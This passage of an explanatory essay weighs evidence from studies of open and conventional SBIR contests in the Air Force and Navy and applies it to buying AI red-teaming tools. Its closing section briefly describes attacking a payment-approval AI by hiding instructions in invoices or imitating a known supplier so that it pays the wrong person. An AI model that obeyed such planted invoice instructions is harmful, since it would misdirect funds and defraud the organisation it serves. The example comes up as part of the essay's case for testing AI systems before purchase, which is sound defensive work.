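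The tests make it likely that something about the open program mattered besides who applied. The freedom to propose an idea may not have been the whole reason, because open winners also had to spend their three months looking for a customer. The Air Force's conventional topics came mainly from its research laboratory, which doesn't buy equipment for the units that use it, so a topic written by an office with money to spend might do much better.

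### A later contract doesn't prove the tool was used

Howell and colleagues treat a later DOD contract as a sign that the military adopted the firm's technology. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, their summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, says that an open award raises the chance of "the military adopting the new technology" by 11 points. The data don't show adoption, because the study counts any DOD contract above $50,000 outside SBIR, and Howell and colleagues acknowledge that the contract need not involve the technology the award paid for. They had no contract summaries to check whether it did.

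Their own examples show the difference. Ascendant Engineering Solutions won a conventional award in 2016 to work on gimbals (pivoting mounts) and a $7.5 million Air Force contract for gimbals in 2018. The award plausibly led to the contract. Aevum, which designs rockets that launch from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. The award may have helped Aevum meet the right people, but a feasibility study could hardly have produced the rocket in two months.

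Like the National Academies' counts, the measure can miss real use. If a command ran an AI testing tool every day under a $40,000 subscription, the study would not count that use.

The authors defend the measure by arguing that a main aim of the reform was to bring new firms into defense work. It is a good measure for that purpose, and about half of the winners' later contracts came from outside the Air Force. An agency that wants to know whether its AI is being tested needs different evidence, such as records of who ran the tool and what they fixed afterward.

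### The Small Business Technology Council's objections

The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC) is a trade association of small technology companies, many of them SBIR firms. It commented on the 2021 draft of the study at the Air Force's request. SBTC wanted the Air Force to reverse its budget split and spend 80 percent on conventional topics. Its members had money at stake, but the study wasn't independent either, since co-author Rathje worked for the Air Force.

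The published paper answers some of SBTC's objections well:

- **Earlier investors.** SBTC suspected that open winners attracted venture capital because most of them already had it. In the final sample fewer than one applicant in ten did, and adjusting for earlier investment leaves the result almost unchanged.
- **Raw success rates.** SBTC pointed out that in the draft, 32 percent of conventional firms later won other DOD contracts, compared with 15 percent of open ones. But conventional applicants had high rates whether they won or lost, so the award wasn't the reason.
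- **Too little time.** SBTC doubted that awards from 2017 to 2019 could have matured by 2021. The final paper adds more time and finds no benefit from much older conventional awards. It still can't show what open awards lead to after ten years.

SBTC also objected that nothing linked the later contracts to the contest topics, and that objection still stands. It preferred to judge the program by Phase III contracts, reasoning that a program manager who voluntarily spends money on a technology must want it. This is a better test of demand in principle, but DOD's Phase III labels are unreliable. By SBTC's count, Air Force Phase III spending more than doubled between fiscal years 2018 and 2020, then fell by a third in the first nine months of 2021. SBTC blamed the reform, but Phase III contracts often come years after the original research, so a drop that soon could have many other causes.

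SBTC also objected on legal grounds. An agency can skip competition in Phase III because the firm has already won a competition. SBTC argued that a "cagefight" among 1,300 companies with unrelated ideas isn't a competition to meet any particular need, and predicted that rivals would protest.

The point matters for AI testing because a red-teaming tool could win an open award by outscoring proposals for a battery and a drone, without competing against another red-teaming tool. SBIR law gives the winner the same Phase III rights as any other firm, so a protest on this ground alone would probably fail. But an agency about to spend a lot on the tool would have learned almost nothing about the alternatives from the contest.

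### How many prototypes should a buyer pay for?

A conventional contest can at least have several firms work on the same problem. *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests* (Bhattacharya, 2021) uses the Navy's SBIR contests to study how many firms an agency should fund at each stage. The Navy's records are better for this than the Air Force data because they track delivery contracts that result directly from SBIR research.

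An earlier draft, Bhattacharya (2018), covers contests the Navy opened between 2000 and 2012. Most began with two or three firms, and 83 percent reached the prototype stage, usually with only one firm left. About 11 percent of the contests that reached that stage led to a delivery contract. Having one more firm build a prototype was associated with a 7.6-percentage-point higher chance of delivery, and 10 percent more prototype funding with a 1.6-point higher chance.

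These are correlations, and the Navy may fund a second prototype, or a more expensive one, because it already wants the product badly. The published paper tries to address this with a mathematical model of the contest. In the model, firms spend money in Phase I to find a workable idea and in Phase II to make it cheaper to deliver. The Navy then buys from one firm at most, and only if the product is worth more than it costs to deliver. The firm and the Navy share the difference.

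Nobody can directly observe a product's value to the Navy, so Bhattacharya infers it from spending. He assumes that a firm spends another dollar on research only if it expects at least a dollar back, and that the Navy never pays more than a product is worth.

According to a Microeconomic Insights summary of this paper, the model suggests that firms capture about half of the net benefit they create. Inviting more firms to the later stages would raise the total net benefit by about 25 percent. But DOD would be better off with about half the current competition, because it pays for the extra prototypes while the firms keep much of the gain.

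A second prototype is valuable in the model because most prototypes fail. Bhattacharya's supplement simulates a contest that starts with four firms. Letting two of them build prototypes instead of one adds about 1.25 times the net benefit of a single-firm contest, after allowing for changes in the firms' effort. A rival at the prototype stage discourages firms only slightly, because the rival will probably fail.

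The model's explanation of failure is doubtful for AI testing tools. In the model, a product goes without a delivery contract only when it costs more than it is worth. The imaginary firm's tool worked and was cheap, but it had no budget line and no security approval. A second firm would have run into the same obstacles, so paying for two prototypes would not have doubled the chance of a purchase.

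The model also assumes that the Navy needs only one winner, which makes sense for a submarine part. But two red-teaming tools may find different weaknesses, so an agency might reasonably buy both. Funding two would also show how much each one misses, which the engineer in the example never learned. This comparison could justify a second prototype even if it didn't raise the chance of a sale.

### Which kind of contest suits AI testing?

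Open contests are useful for AI testing because firms often hear about new attacks before military planners do. An agency that can only ask for tests it has already thought of will miss some of the worst problems. Open awards also seem to do more for companies outside the defense industry, which is encouraging for a testing firm that already sells to banks.

The $50,000 award would cover the imaginary firm's salaries for only 18 days of a three-month project, so the firm would need other income or a nearly finished product. It would also have to spend much of the three months finding an office that wanted the tool.

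A topic specified by the government may come with an office that could buy the result. According to Bhattacharya's draft, the offices that manage Navy programs developed more than 80 percent of the Navy's SBIR topics. The Army likewise wrote its AI testing topics with Project Linchpin as the intended user. But even with the Navy's close ties to buyers, most prototypes never led to a delivery contract. When the office that will pay also writes the topic, it can leave out tests it doesn't want to face.

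Neither study tested the approach that looks most promising for AI evaluation, in which the buyer specifies the problem and lets firms choose the method. An office that uses an AI system to approve payments could ask firms to find ways to make the system pay the wrong person. One firm might hide instructions in invoices, and another might imitate a known supplier. The office would have a reason to fix whatever the firms found, and it could run both tools on the same system before buying either. The Defense Innovation Unit's call for Project AMMO worked in a similar way, with the Navy as the customer from the start.
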